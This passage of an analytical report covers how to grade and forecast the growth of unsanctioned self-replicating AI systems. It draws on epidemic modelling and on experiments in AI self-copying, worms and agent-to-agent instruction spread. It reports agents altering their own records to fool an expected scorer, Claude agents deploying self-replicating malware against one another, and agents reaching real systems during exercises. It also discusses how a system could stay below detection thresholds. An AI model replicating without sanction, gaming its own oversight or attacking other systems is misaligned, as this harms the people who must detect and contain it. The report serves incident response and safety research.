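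Away from that threshold, systems with the same reproduction number can grow at very different rates. The simple model in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* has one rate at which infectious people infect others and another at which they stop being infectious. The reproduction number is the first rate divided by the second, while the growth rate is the first minus the second. An AI system whose copies each last a day on average and produce two new copies in that time has a reproduction number of 2, and so does one whose copies last 90 days and produce two. But the first system's copies double in number about every 17 hours, and the second's about every 62 days. If each copy occupied one GPU, growing from 100 GPUs to 6,400 would take the first system about four days and the second a little over a year.

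A reproduction number is therefore a poor measure of urgency unless one also knows how long a generation takes. *The importance of the generation interval in investigating dynamics and control* points out that epidemiologists usually estimate the growth rate from counts of new infections, then use that rate and the typical time between one infection and the next to infer the reproduction number. Responders to an AI incident would probably also have a series of counts, but only a vague idea of how long each copy takes to make another.

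The reproduction number is more useful for choosing countermeasures that block a fixed share of new infections, as vaccination does. At a reproduction number of 2, blocking more than half of new infections is enough to make an outbreak shrink, however fast it was growing. For measures that find and isolate existing cases, Dushoff and Park argue that the growth rate gives the clearer view. Closing off machines that an AI system hasn't reached yet is more like vaccination, and shutting down running copies is more like isolation.

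*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI agents that pick up unsafe behaviour from one another. In the simplest version, it is the number of agents that an affected agent passes material to before it recovers or is contained, multiplied by the probability that a recipient adopts the behaviour. Below one, the expected size of the outbreak is finite. At 0.5, one affected agent leads on average to a total of two, counting itself, and at 0.9 to a total of ten. Above one, a very large outbreak is possible, but the chain can still die out early by chance. Wu and colleagues caution that limited capacity and repeated contact between the same agents can shift the threshold. They didn't measure the contact and recovery rates that the formula needs, so their experiments give no reproduction number for any real group of agents.

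An incident can still be dangerous when its reproduction number is below one. A system with 12,800 GPUs whose holdings halved every 30 days would spend a month above the danger threshold.

### The older debate about takeoff speed

People have classified AI growth by the time it leaves them to react since at least 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Bostrom distinguished three speeds for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, the speed affects which responses are feasible. People could negotiate treaties and build new institutions if they had decades, but with only minutes they would have to rely on what they had set up beforehand. Gruetzemacher's automatic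 circuit-breakers are based on the same reasoning.

Labels for takeoff speed have never been very consistent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define takeoff in nearly the same way as Bostrom, but they count a transition lasting months as fast, while he would call it moderate.

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff based on how growth accelerates. As AI Impacts reports it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An advantage over Bostrom's classes is that nobody has to decide when AI reached human level or became superintelligent. The four-year doubling would also appear in ordinary economic statistics, as a warning that faster ones might follow.

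Both framings, and most advice that builds on them, concern the whole AI transition rather than single incidents. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. Measurements of incidents must also keep pace with growth, but on a very different timescale. A weekly count would be more than enough for C, but B would pass the threshold before the second count. Christiano's definition wouldn't capture B, because 6,400 GPUs are far too few to measurably affect world output.

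## Counting holdings and estimating growth during an incident

The invented cases came with exact holdings and doubling times. In a real incident, someone has to decide what to count, then estimate both figures from partial records while the system is still running.

### What goes into a count

| Holding | Possible unit | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chips controlled now, or chip-hours used so far | How easily the system could get more |
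| Money | Balance the system can spend | Credit and free services |
| Running copies | Copies active at one moment | How capable or busy each copy is |
| Accounts | Working logins | What each login permits |
| Administrator rights | Machines or users the rights cover | How much damage the rights allow |

These don't add up to one number, partly because they overlap. A copy running on a GPU that the system rents with stolen money would appear in three rows of the table.

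Converting one kind of resource into another also requires arbitrary choices. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, a balance of $48,000 buys 24,000 GPU-hours, which could mean 1,000 GPUs for a day or 100 GPUs for ten days. Someone has to pick a period to convert the money into a number of GPUs, and that choice could move the system up or down a grade. Copies are also hard to convert, because one copy of a large model may need several GPUs, while a single GPU can run many copies of a small one.

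Administrator rights are the hardest resource to fit into a count of holdings. On March 11, 2026, attackers reportedly used a compromised administrator account at the medical technology company Stryker to wipe tens of thousands of employees' devices, according to Digital Watch's *Stryker cyberattack wipes devices via Microsoft environment without malware*. A week later CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, urged other organisations to secure their device management systems.

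A hacktivist group claimed responsibility for that attack, but an unsanctioned AI system with the same account could have done the same damage with no other accounts, no chips and no money. A count of accounts would rank that system below a spam bot with 500 free email addresses. Case A has 3,200 GPUs but might be unable to wipe any machine outside its own cluster.

Responders could instead count the machines that an account covers. This is better, but it makes holdings jump. A system with 100 machines that obtained an account covering 25,600 would go through eight doublings in one step, and responders could not have predicted this from its earlier doubling time.

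A scale can also count access as a resource without measuring the amount. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a case in which Anthropic's model Claude reached real systems during a hacking exercise and treated them as part of it. The paper classifies this case as unauthorised resource acquisition.

### Resources that distort the total

A system can use resources without holding them. If it sends questions to a commercial AI model, the model runs on chips that the provider controls, and the provider can close the account. Bollinger and colleagues argue that as AI systems do more of their computing while answering questions, what an agent can do with access to a model will matter more, and theft of the model itself will become less central.

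Chip-hours measure use, so systems with very different holdings can have the same total. Running 100 GPUs for a day and running 2,400 GPUs for an hour both use 2,400 chip-hours. That total is a reasonable basis for billing, but a responder who wants to know how many machines to disconnect needs the number of chips.

Cumulative counts cause a different problem, because they can never fall. Suppose a system starts 50 new copies every day and each copy lasts exactly one day. The number running is always 50, so the system isn't growing. But the total number of copies ever started goes from 50 on the first day to 100 on the second, which looks like a doubling time of one day. A cumulative count would keep rising even if defenders were removing copies faster than the system could replace them.

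Responders also have to separate what a system gained on its own from what its operator gave it. Suppose the number of copies rises from 200 to 300 in a day, but the operator launched 80 of the new ones. The doubling time appears to be 1.7 days. Without the operator's 80, the number would have risen from 200 to 220, a doubling time of about 7.3 days. All 300 copies count as holdings because all of them may be dangerous, but a forecast of the system's own growth should exclude the 80, since the operator can stop launching more.

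Both problems affect the best-known figure from the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board. That figure is a cumulative total, and it rose partly because OpenAI launched more agents.

Leaving out everything the operator provided would also be a mistake. The Amazon coding agent that caused a 13-hour outage apparently used access it already had, so a count of only what it gained would have been zero.

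### Doubling time from two counts

If responders count S₁ copies and then S₂ copies a time t later, and growth is exponential, the doubling time is

D = t × ln 2 / ln(S₂/S₁)

This is the formula for the time to the threshold, solved for D. If a system has 100 copies on Monday and 150 on Thursday, D is 3 × 0.693/0.405, or about 5.1 days. Equal counts give no doubling time, because the logarithm is zero. If the count has fallen, D is negative, and its absolute value is the halving time.

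Small errors in the counts can change the growth estimate a lot. Suppose each true number could be 20% above or below the count. Monday's number is then between 80 and 120, and Thursday's is between 120 and 180. The doubling time could be as short as 2.6 days, or the system might not have grown at all.

Waiting would narrow the estimate of the doubling time. If the counts kept growing at the same rate, they would reach about 506 twelve days after the Monday count. With the same 20% errors, the doubling time would be between 4.1 and 6.8 days. That range would probably be good enough to act on, but the system would be five times as large by then.

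Responders who have only one count can estimate growth by assuming the incident began with a single copy, but the result depends on the starting date they assume. If they count 64 copies, the number has doubled six times. The doubling time is one day if the incident began six days ago, but five days if it began 30 days ago.

Epidemiologists had this problem with the first Covid-19 outbreak, in Wuhan. Studies put the start of exponential growth anywhere from the end of November to December 31, 2019. *A quantitative compendium of COVID-19 epidemiology* (2020) attributes most of the wide variation in the studies' growth estimates to that choice, with late start dates producing the short doubling times.

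### When the search improves

The most likely error in the early days of an incident is to mistake a better search for a growing system. Suppose investigators find 10 copies one day, which is half of all copies, and 20 the next day, which is 80% because they have better tools. The total has grown from 20 to 25, an increase of 25%, but the raw counts would suggest that the system doubles every 24 hours.

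| | First day | Second day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies found | 10 | 20 | 24 hours |
| Share of all copies found | 50% | 80% | |
| Copies running | 20 | 25 | About 75 hours |

The true doubling time is 24 × 0.693/0.223, or about 75 hours. Six more doublings would therefore take almost 19 days, which leaves enough time for a 14-day response, whereas six days would not.

The two effects add up neatly when measured in doublings:

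apparent doublings = true doublings + log₂(later share found / earlier share found)

Here the system's holdings grew by 0.32 of a doubling. The other 0.68, about two thirds of the apparent growth, came from the investigators' search.

If the search finds a constant share of holdings, it does not distort the growth estimate, however small that share is. Brinks, Küchenhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemiological measures for assessing the dynamics of the SARS-CoV-2-outbreak*, tested this with a simulated 60-day outbreak. When testing found a constant 10% of cases, the cumulative count was 90% too low, but the doubling time was exactly right. When testing improved over the early weeks, the doubling time on day 15 was 20% too short, which was still a smaller error than in the cumulative count, which was 54% too low.

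Responders who have found an unknown but steady fraction of the copies can tell how fast the system is growing, even though they can't tell how large it is. This is an advantage of basing a grade on growth rather than holdings.

The share is unlikely to be steady at the start of an AI incident, because investigators begin with almost nothing and may learn what to look for within hours. The known number can then change enormously without any growth. For example, an independent review raised the known number of agents attacking Hugging Face from one or two to about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). With the implementation they used, Brinks and colleagues also had to wait ten days before they could estimate a doubling time, and Case B would have passed its danger threshold by then, on day 6.

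Later in an incident, counts can instead understate growth. If a team can confirm at most 20 copies a day, its daily figure would stay at 20 while the real number rose from 25 to 400, and the incident would appear to have levelled off. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* warns of a similar problem in epidemics, where a falling reporting rate can easily make growth look slower than it is.

Responders can't tell from the counts alone what share of the holdings they have found, so they can't correct for it without other information. *Evaluating undercounts in epidemics* examines a published method for estimating this kind of share from case counts, and shows that during steady exponential growth the result depends only on the growth rate. If cases doubled every day, the method's estimate would be that investigators had found at most a third of them, whether the true share was 5% or 95%.

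A second, independent search makes it possible to estimate how many copies have not been found. Suppose team A finds 12 copies, team B finds 10, and six copies are on both lists. Team B has found half of the copies team A found, so it has probably found about half of all copies, which puts the total at about 20. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The calculation assumes that every copy is equally easy to find. If both teams tend to miss the same copies, the estimate is too low.

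An easier precaution is to record how many machines the investigators searched each day, along with the number of copies they found. *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19* suggests watching the percentage of tests that come back positive, because a drift in it can mean that the share of cases being detected is changing. This sign isn't reliable, but a count of copies is hard to interpret without a record of the search.

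### A few copies that do most of the spreading

Even perfect counts can give a poor estimate of growth while the numbers are small. If most copies produce no further copies and a few produce many, growth on a given day depends on whether one of those few happens to be active.

Pozderac and Skinner (2021), in *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2 in the USA*, derive the size of this effect. Let μ be the average number of people whom an infected person infects per day, σ the standard deviation of infectiousness between people, and I the number of people currently infected. Early in an outbreak, the variance of the daily growth rate is

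(μ + σ²)/I

The first two weeks of Covid-19 cases in US counties gave estimates of 0.18 for the average growth rate, μ, and 0.59 or more for σ. With 10 cases, the standard deviation of the growth rate is about 0.23, which is larger than the average. An outbreak with a true doubling time of about four days could easily appear to be doubling every two days, or not growing. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is only 0.023. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases, so the estimate becomes reliable only once the outbreak is much larger.

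A set of simulations from September 2026 suggests that AI copies do not spread more evenly than people do, even though the copies can be identical. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied how harmful instructions pass between AI assistants that read and write shared documents. The largest simulations used three invented workplaces or social groups, each with 30 assistants, up to 60 time steps, and three documents that carried the instructions at the start. The researchers ran four AI models once in each setting, for 12 runs in total, and all assistants in a run used the same model.

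The instructions spread very unevenly. Among assistants that picked them up in the first 30 steps, 43% passed them to nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 62% of the infections this group produced. The figures for all infected assistants are 53% and 69%, but they exaggerate the imbalance because assistants infected near the end had little time to infect others.

The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 assistants directly, and each had its documents read by more assistants than any other in its run. So identical copies can spread very unequally because of where they are. An AI system's copies might differ in the same way if only one had access to a widely used server.

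The simulations also show how much one copy can distort an average. With the model Kimi-K2.6, the 25 assistants infected by step 15 infected an average of 2.1 others each. One assistant caused 19 of those roughly 53 infections, and without it the average would have been about 1.4. Not every model produced such an extreme imbalance. With GPT-5.6 Luna, no assistant infected more than three others.

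A quiet period can be equally misleading. In one run, a chain of infections stopped for 23 steps and then reached five more assistants, because documents carrying the instructions were still circulating. Responders who stopped counting after ten quiet steps would have missed those five assistants.

These results concern the spread of instructions among assistants that already existed, and the runs measured no gain in resources such as chips or money. The number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two steps, because people's schedules determined when the assistants exchanged documents. The steps don't correspond to hours or days, so the simulations can't supply a doubling time for a real incident. The reason to distrust growth estimates based on a couple of dozen copies still applies to real incidents.

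### Which incidents people notice

The errors discussed so far concern a single known incident. To judge whether its growth is unusual, responders would also want to compare it with earlier incidents, and the known ones may not be typical.

Suppose an alarm goes off whenever a system reaches 1,000 GPUs, and every system starts with one. A system that doubles its GPUs daily sets off the alarm after ten days, while one that doubles them every 90 days takes almost two and a half years. If 50 systems of each kind started on the same day, then after a year investigators would know of all the fast ones and none of the slow ones. They would conclude that unsanctioned systems typically double every day, and they would miss half of the systems running.

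The direction of this bias depends on how people find incidents, though. Suppose there is no alarm, but each system has a 1% chance per day of being discovered by accident, whatever its size. Case B takes six days to reach the danger threshold, so the chance that anyone notices it in time is about 6%. Case C takes 540 days, so the chance is over 99%. Slow systems are therefore more likely to be discovered by accident, while alarms based on size catch more of the fast ones. Real incidents are probably found in both ways, so it's hard to know which kind is overrepresented in a collection of known incidents.

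Attention also affects incident counts. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) note that details of many other cases involving OpenAI's agents surfaced in the two weeks before their September 14 essay, when the Hugging Face attack was already famous. A chart of incidents by date of discovery would show a surge in September, whether or not incidents had become more common. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI capabilities, which would leave more incidents uncounted.

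Selection also affects estimates within one incident, because many chains of copying die out by chance before anyone sees them, and those that survive tend to have grown unusually fast early on. *Redefining and estimating the early-phase reproduction ratio for epidemic outbreaks* (Wang and Valdano, 2026) reports this effect in simulated epidemics, where early estimates of the reproduction number were noisy and tended to be too high for small outbreaks.

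Estimates of how long a copy takes to make another copy have a related bias. If copying takes anywhere from one to 20 days, responders on day 5 can have seen only the quick cases. Britton and Scalia Tomba (2019), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, warn that exponential growth makes this bias worse, because most infections in a fast-growing outbreak are recent and have had little time to lead to others.

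### Systems that adapt to the measure

Unlike a virus, an AI system might use information about how people grade incidents to keep its own grade low. It could keep the measured quantity just below the level that triggers a response, or rely on resources that the grade leaves out.

Some evidence already suggests that AI agents respond to how they expect people to judge them. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident altered parts of their own records because they wrongly expected a scorer to check them, though Wijk and colleagues saw only small-scale changes. People may also depend on AI systems to do the counting. Investigators of that incident relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that they didn't believe it had deceived them but had no way to confirm this.

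A grade can still be useful when a system adapts to it, because the system may have to give up most of its growth to avoid a high grade. Suppose serious action begins whenever the doubling time falls below seven days, and Case B lengthens its doubling time to eight days to avoid this. B then needs 48 days to reach the danger threshold instead of six, which leaves time for a 14-day response if anyone decides to start one.

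A system that waits is more worrying. Suppose serious action begins at 1,000 GPUs, and a system that can double its holdings daily stays at 900. Its holdings are below the limit and its growth rate is zero, so it gets a low grade on both measures. Once it resumes doubling, it will reach 6,400 GPUs in less than three days.

One reply is to grade on upper bounds, assuming the worst the evidence allows. This removes much of the benefit of hiding, because poor information raises the grade. But the bounds can be very wide. Suppose responders find 10 copies one day and 20 the next, and know only that they found at least half of the copies each time. The true number was between 10 and 20 on the first day and between 20 and 40 on the second, so the system might be doubling every 12 hours or not growing at all. Always assuming the fastest possible growth would produce many false alarms, and Gruetzemacher's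 more drastic responses would do great harm in those cases.

Another option is to grade on demonstrated capacity to grow, using the fastest growth that the system has shown or that the same model achieves in tests. This would catch the system waiting at 900 GPUs if it had ever doubled in a day. However, a small incident involving a very capable model would get a high grade, even if one agent had only opened one unauthorised account. A brief early burst could also be luck, and a grade based on the fastest growth ever seen would never fall, even after defenders had removed nearly all the copies. Tests could also underestimate growth, since a system that holds back during an incident might hold back in a test too.

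Responders could also rely on records that the system doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's bills and network logs. Bollinger and colleagues consider billing anomalies a useful complement to network traffic, but most companies that have such records aren't watching for AI safety risks. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of detecting unexpected replication across infrastructure as low from outside, and high if regulators have access. Better counts would therefore probably require governments to look at the records of many customers who have done nothing wrong.

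## Growth measured in experiments and assumed in forecasts

When the counts from an incident are poor, responders could fall back on how fast the same model has spread in tests. Before 2026, they would have had almost no such data to use. In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families that a self-copying AI agent would need to manage, such as renting a cloud server. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number fell to nine. The models struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

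According to UK AISI, RepliBench tests the components of replication rather than the whole process. It therefore doesn't measure how many copies a model could make per day. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed passing identity checks for cloud computing among the steps that models couldn't complete reliably.

### Three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, reported tests of the whole process. Air and colleagues gave an AI agent a single prompt that named a target machine and told the agent to break in and install a working copy of an AI model there. The targets were deliberately weak. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

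The Qwen models in the study copied themselves. They are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the files needed to run them. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own files, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model | Successes, leaving out refusals | Success rate | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% | 6 of 43 |
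| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 46 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 11 of 59 |

Refusals matter for growth because a copy that refuses the task doesn't spread. If they count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate falls from 33% to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19% to 7%. The samples are also small, so with 16 successes in 48 runs, Qwen3.6-27B's true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 47%. But the change between generations is much too large to be chance. Claude's rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, so any growth estimate based on a particular model will probably be out of date within a year.

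Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could copy itself. They launched Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India without further human help. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes in total, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

The experiment produced a chain in which each copy made one further copy, so the number of running systems grew linearly. It went from one to two, three and four, and at the same pace would have reached only 14 after 12 hours. The experiment showed that copies can reproduce, which exponential growth requires, but it didn't measure exponential growth.

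### What branching would imply

Growth would be exponential if every copy kept trying to make more. Suppose each one makes an attempt every 54 minutes and succeeds a third of the time, the rate for Qwen3.6-27B. The number of copies then grows by a third every 54 minutes, and the doubling time is

D = 54 minutes × ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 130 minutes

or about 2.2 hours. One copy would become about 46 in 12 hours. That is roughly 11 times as fast as Case B, the invented system that doubled daily, and at this rate 100 copies would become 6,400 in 13 hours.

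The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Failed attempts take as long as successful ones. The 54 minutes come from a run in which all three attempts succeeded.
- Copies of copies succeed as often as the original.
- Each copy always has a new target, and no two copies waste time on the same machine.
- Nobody removes any copies.
- Every copy keeps trying and never refuses.

The second assumption is doubtful. With Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for a copy of that copy and 6% for the next one. The targets also differed, so the copies may not have been worse. But at 6%, with the same 54 minutes per attempt, the doubling time would be almost 11 hours instead of 2.2.

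Palisade published a simulator that makes a similar calculation. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours when set to Claude Opus's success rate with an unlimited supply of targets, a doubling time of about 53 minutes. The researchers call this an upper limit, but it is arguably too high even for that, because the copies would have to be about as good at spreading as Opus. In the experiment, Opus installed a Qwen model that succeeded 19% of the time. At that rate, with 54 minutes per attempt, one copy would become about ten in 12 hours.

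### A worm on a network of 33 machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a University of Toronto experiment that allowed branching. It used a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, with an open-weight AI model making its decisions. The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, for seven days each time. Every machine had at least one deliberate weakness and none had active defences. Unlike Palisade's agent, the worm had to find its own targets.

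On average, Guan and colleagues' worm copied itself to 20.4 machines. Its longest line of descent averaged 5.1 generations, with a maximum of seven. At that average, each generation took about 33 hours, compared with 54 minutes in Palisade's chain. The studies used different models and targets, which may explain some of the gap. Two other possible causes are the hundreds of model calls the worm needed for each target and its failed attempts to break in, which outnumbered the successful ones. A single successful chain doesn't show how much such failures slow a worm.

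The worm went from one machine to 21.4 in a week, including the machine it started from. That is 4.4 doublings, so the average doubling time was about 1.6 days. At that rate, the worm would have been on about 460 machines after two weeks, but the network had only 33.

The average also hides how growth changed during the week. Guan and colleagues report that growth was "initially linear" and then slowed as the number of infected machines approached the size of the network and mostly difficult machines were left. The worm took about five days to reach half the network. If that means 16 or 17 machines with a running copy, the figures are roughly as follows.

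| Period | Machines gained per day | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| First five days | 3.3 | 1.2 days |
| Last two days | 2 | 7 days |
| Whole week | 2.9 | 1.6 days |

Even the 1.2-day doubling time is an average over very different growth rates. At a steady 3.3 new machines a day, the first doubling takes about seven hours and the fourth takes more than two days.

A logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, doesn't correct well for the small network, because it assumes that growth is exponential at first and the worm's wasn't. Fitted to the start and end of the week, the curve gives a doubling time of 1.2 days with unlimited targets. But it starts too slowly, putting the worm on about 12 machines after five days, when the real figure was about 17.

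The supply of computing power may explain some of this. To run all 15 trials at once, the researchers served every copy's model calls from a shared pool of 30 GPUs, which could handle roughly ten requests at a time for each trial. Twenty copies would therefore have had about as much computing power between them as ten. More copies wouldn't have meant proportionally more attempts, so one would expect linear growth. At the start, the pool gave the worm more computing power than a single GPU would have, and Guan and colleagues warn that their spreading times may be optimistic for this reason.

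The count of 20.4 machines is also a poor guide to how much computing power such a worm would hold. Only five of the 33 machines stood in for GPU machines, and the others depended on computing power elsewhere. In a separate test on those five, with real GPUs attached and access already provided, the worm set up a full copy with its own working model in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). It set up an ordinary copy, which relies on a model running elsewhere, in 93.8%. On a larger network, the number of copies and the number of GPUs could have quite different doubling times.

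### An instruction that spreads between agents

A third study has the most alarming growth figures, but they measure the spread of a harmful instruction, not growth in resources. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a message designed to make an AI agent adopt such an instruction and pass it on to other agents. The study ran 2,250 trials on OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal AI agents, with five different models. The agent adopted the instruction, carried it out and passed it on in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. In chains of up to five further agents, the instruction travelled three to five steps on average, depending on how it was delivered.

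Zhang and colleagues then multiplied each success rate by five, the number of other agents they assumed an infected agent would meet in each round of interaction. This gave reproduction numbers of 4.20 for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.00 for Kimi-K2.5. Nobody observed an infected agent infecting four others, and doubling the assumed number of contacts would double both reproduction numbers.

These numbers are also closer to growth rates than to the usual reproduction number, because they count new infections per round rather than over the whole time an agent stays infected. At 2.00, each infected agent adds two more per round, so the total triples each round and doubles in about 0.6 of a round. At 4.20, it doubles in about 0.4 of a round. Neither doubling time can be converted into hours, because a round could last a minute or a week.

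The study's largest numbers come from a simulation of 40,000 agents with assumed cleanup rates. If operators cleaned up 5% of infected agents per round, about 95% of all agents would eventually be infected, even with Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model. If operators cleaned up 50% per round, between 37% and 58% would be infected, depending on the model.

As in the simulations with shared documents, the instruction spreads among agents that already exist, so nobody's stock of chips or money has to grow. Infected agents could still do harm with the access they have, so they might belong in a count of holdings if one system could direct them. But the fast spread of an instruction isn't evidence that an AI system could acquire GPUs at the same rate.

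### A forecast of 100,000 rogue AIs

The best-developed public scenario of this kind, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, May 2025), has a much slower growth rate. It extends *AI 2027*, a well-known fictional account of rapid AI progress, with "rogue AIs" that copy themselves and run without human oversight. In the story, the first AI able to do this appears in early 2026, and the wave of rogue AIs begins about six months later, when a developer releases a sufficiently capable open model.

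In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, about 100,000 rogue AIs are running by November 2026 and about a million by early 2027. Of the first 100,000, 70% focus on earning money, 20% focus on cyberwarfare, and only 3% have destructive goals.

Growing from 100,000 copies to a million takes 3.3 doublings. If the scenario reaches a million in early April, about five months after the start of November, the doubling time is roughly six weeks, about 460 times as long as the 2.2 hours that branching would imply for Palisade's copies. The scenario's early growth must have been faster. Starting from a single copy at the beginning of July, the number would have to double about every seven days to reach 100,000 by November. If people had launched 1,000 copies at the start, the number would need to double only every 18 or 19 days.

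By early December 2026, no public report described anything close to 100,000 self-copying AI systems. The incidents that companies disclosed began inside their own tests. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, but OpenAI had launched them. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its models reached real organisations during security exercises. None of these incidents came close to involving a population of AI systems that pays for its own growth.

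Some unsanctioned systems may have escaped notice, since two of the three organisations in Anthropic's incidents hadn't detected the activity. It seems much less likely that 100,000 have. According to Air and colleagues, the GPU that their smaller Qwen models need rents for $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, 100,000 copies with one GPU each would cost $2.4 million to $4.8 million a day. Somebody would probably have noticed bills, thefts or earnings on that scale.

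The scenario was more accurate about capability. It predicted an AI that could copy itself by early 2026, and in May Palisade demonstrated a limited version of this with models that anyone can download. The public record doesn't show which later step did not happen. Copies may have been unable to earn enough or to keep ahead of defenders, or perhaps few people tried to launch them.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". It considers two studies, both from 2025, so it leaves out the newer Palisade and Toronto results. Its main objection is that neither study showed an AI system that kept replicating while it also had to acquire resources and deal with people trying to stop it. The newer results don't show this either.

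The forecast of six-week doublings remains untested because there was no large population to measure. The lack of a large population so far is also weak evidence about how one would behave. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a group of agents that work together to add new members. The group's size doesn't affect whether its gains exceed its losses unless the agents cooperate. When they do, larger groups succeed more often, so there can be a critical size below which a group shrinks and above which it grows.

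Suppose each success adds one new agent per existing member, and a group loses 10% of its agents during each attempt. A group of ten that succeeds 5% of the time shrinks by about 5% per attempt. A group of 1,000 that succeeds 20% of the time grows by 10%, although the individual agents are no more capable. Crawley and Tanaka don't offer the model for precise predictions, and it assumes that chips and other resources stay plentiful. But if it is even roughly right, tests that start with one copy could miss the conditions under which growth takes off, and a group's holdings would help predict its growth rate.

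### From the laboratory to the outside world

Laboratory growth rates are measured without most of the obstacles that would slow a system down outside the lab. One security expert, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared test environments like Palisade's to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. The Toronto network had no active defences, and every machine on it could reach every other. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case and expect that even basic divisions between parts of a network would substantially limit the worm.

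Chips are another constraint. A full copy of Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two high-end GPUs, and few machines reachable over the internet have suitable ones. Air and colleagues think finding such machines would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Their agents didn't have to find one, because the prompt specified which machine to attack.

Both constraints can greatly change the doubling time. The table repeats the branching calculation with different success rates and different amounts of time that a copy spends looking for each target. The 1% success rate and the three-day search time are invented.

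| Success rate | Search before each attempt | Doubling time without losses |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | None | 2.2 hours |
| 1% | None | 2.6 days |
| 33% | 3 days | 7.3 days |
| 1% | 3 days | 7 months |

In the last row, a copy would have to survive for about ten months on average just to replace itself. If defenders found copies sooner than that, the population would shrink. So the same AI system could double in hours, double in months or die out, depending on conditions that none of these experiments measured. This is a serious problem for grading an incident by the fastest growth that the same model has shown in tests, because almost any model that could copy itself in an easy test would get the highest grade.

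A system that rents its computing power, rather than stealing it, also needs an income. At $1 to $2 an hour, each copy on one GPU would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to keep running, and more to pay for growth. None of the three spreading experiments tested whether a copy could earn this much. A central assumption of the *Rogue Replication Timeline* is that copies can, since its rogue AIs spend most of their earnings on more computing power.

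The experiments also can't show whether a system would try to spread without being told to. Palisade asked for a copy in its prompt, and Air and colleagues say they measured ability rather than inclination. They note that UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

Later evidence is less reassuring. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, every agent concluded that the others were deliberately blocking it, and the agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another. Nobody had asked them to do so, although the researchers had created the conflict.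 The agents spread malware rather than copies of Claude, so the experiment shows a willingness to use replication as a tool more than a drive to multiply.

An AI system needs no inclination of its own to replicate if a person tells it to. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using self-replicating agents than about AI acting uncontrollably on its own. In Ånestrand's scenario, too, people launch most of the early rogue AIs and give them starting funds. Forecasting the number of rogue AIs therefore also requires an estimate of how many people would launch and fund them, which can't be obtained from doubling times measured in a laboratory.

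## The 2026 Hugging Face incident measured both ways

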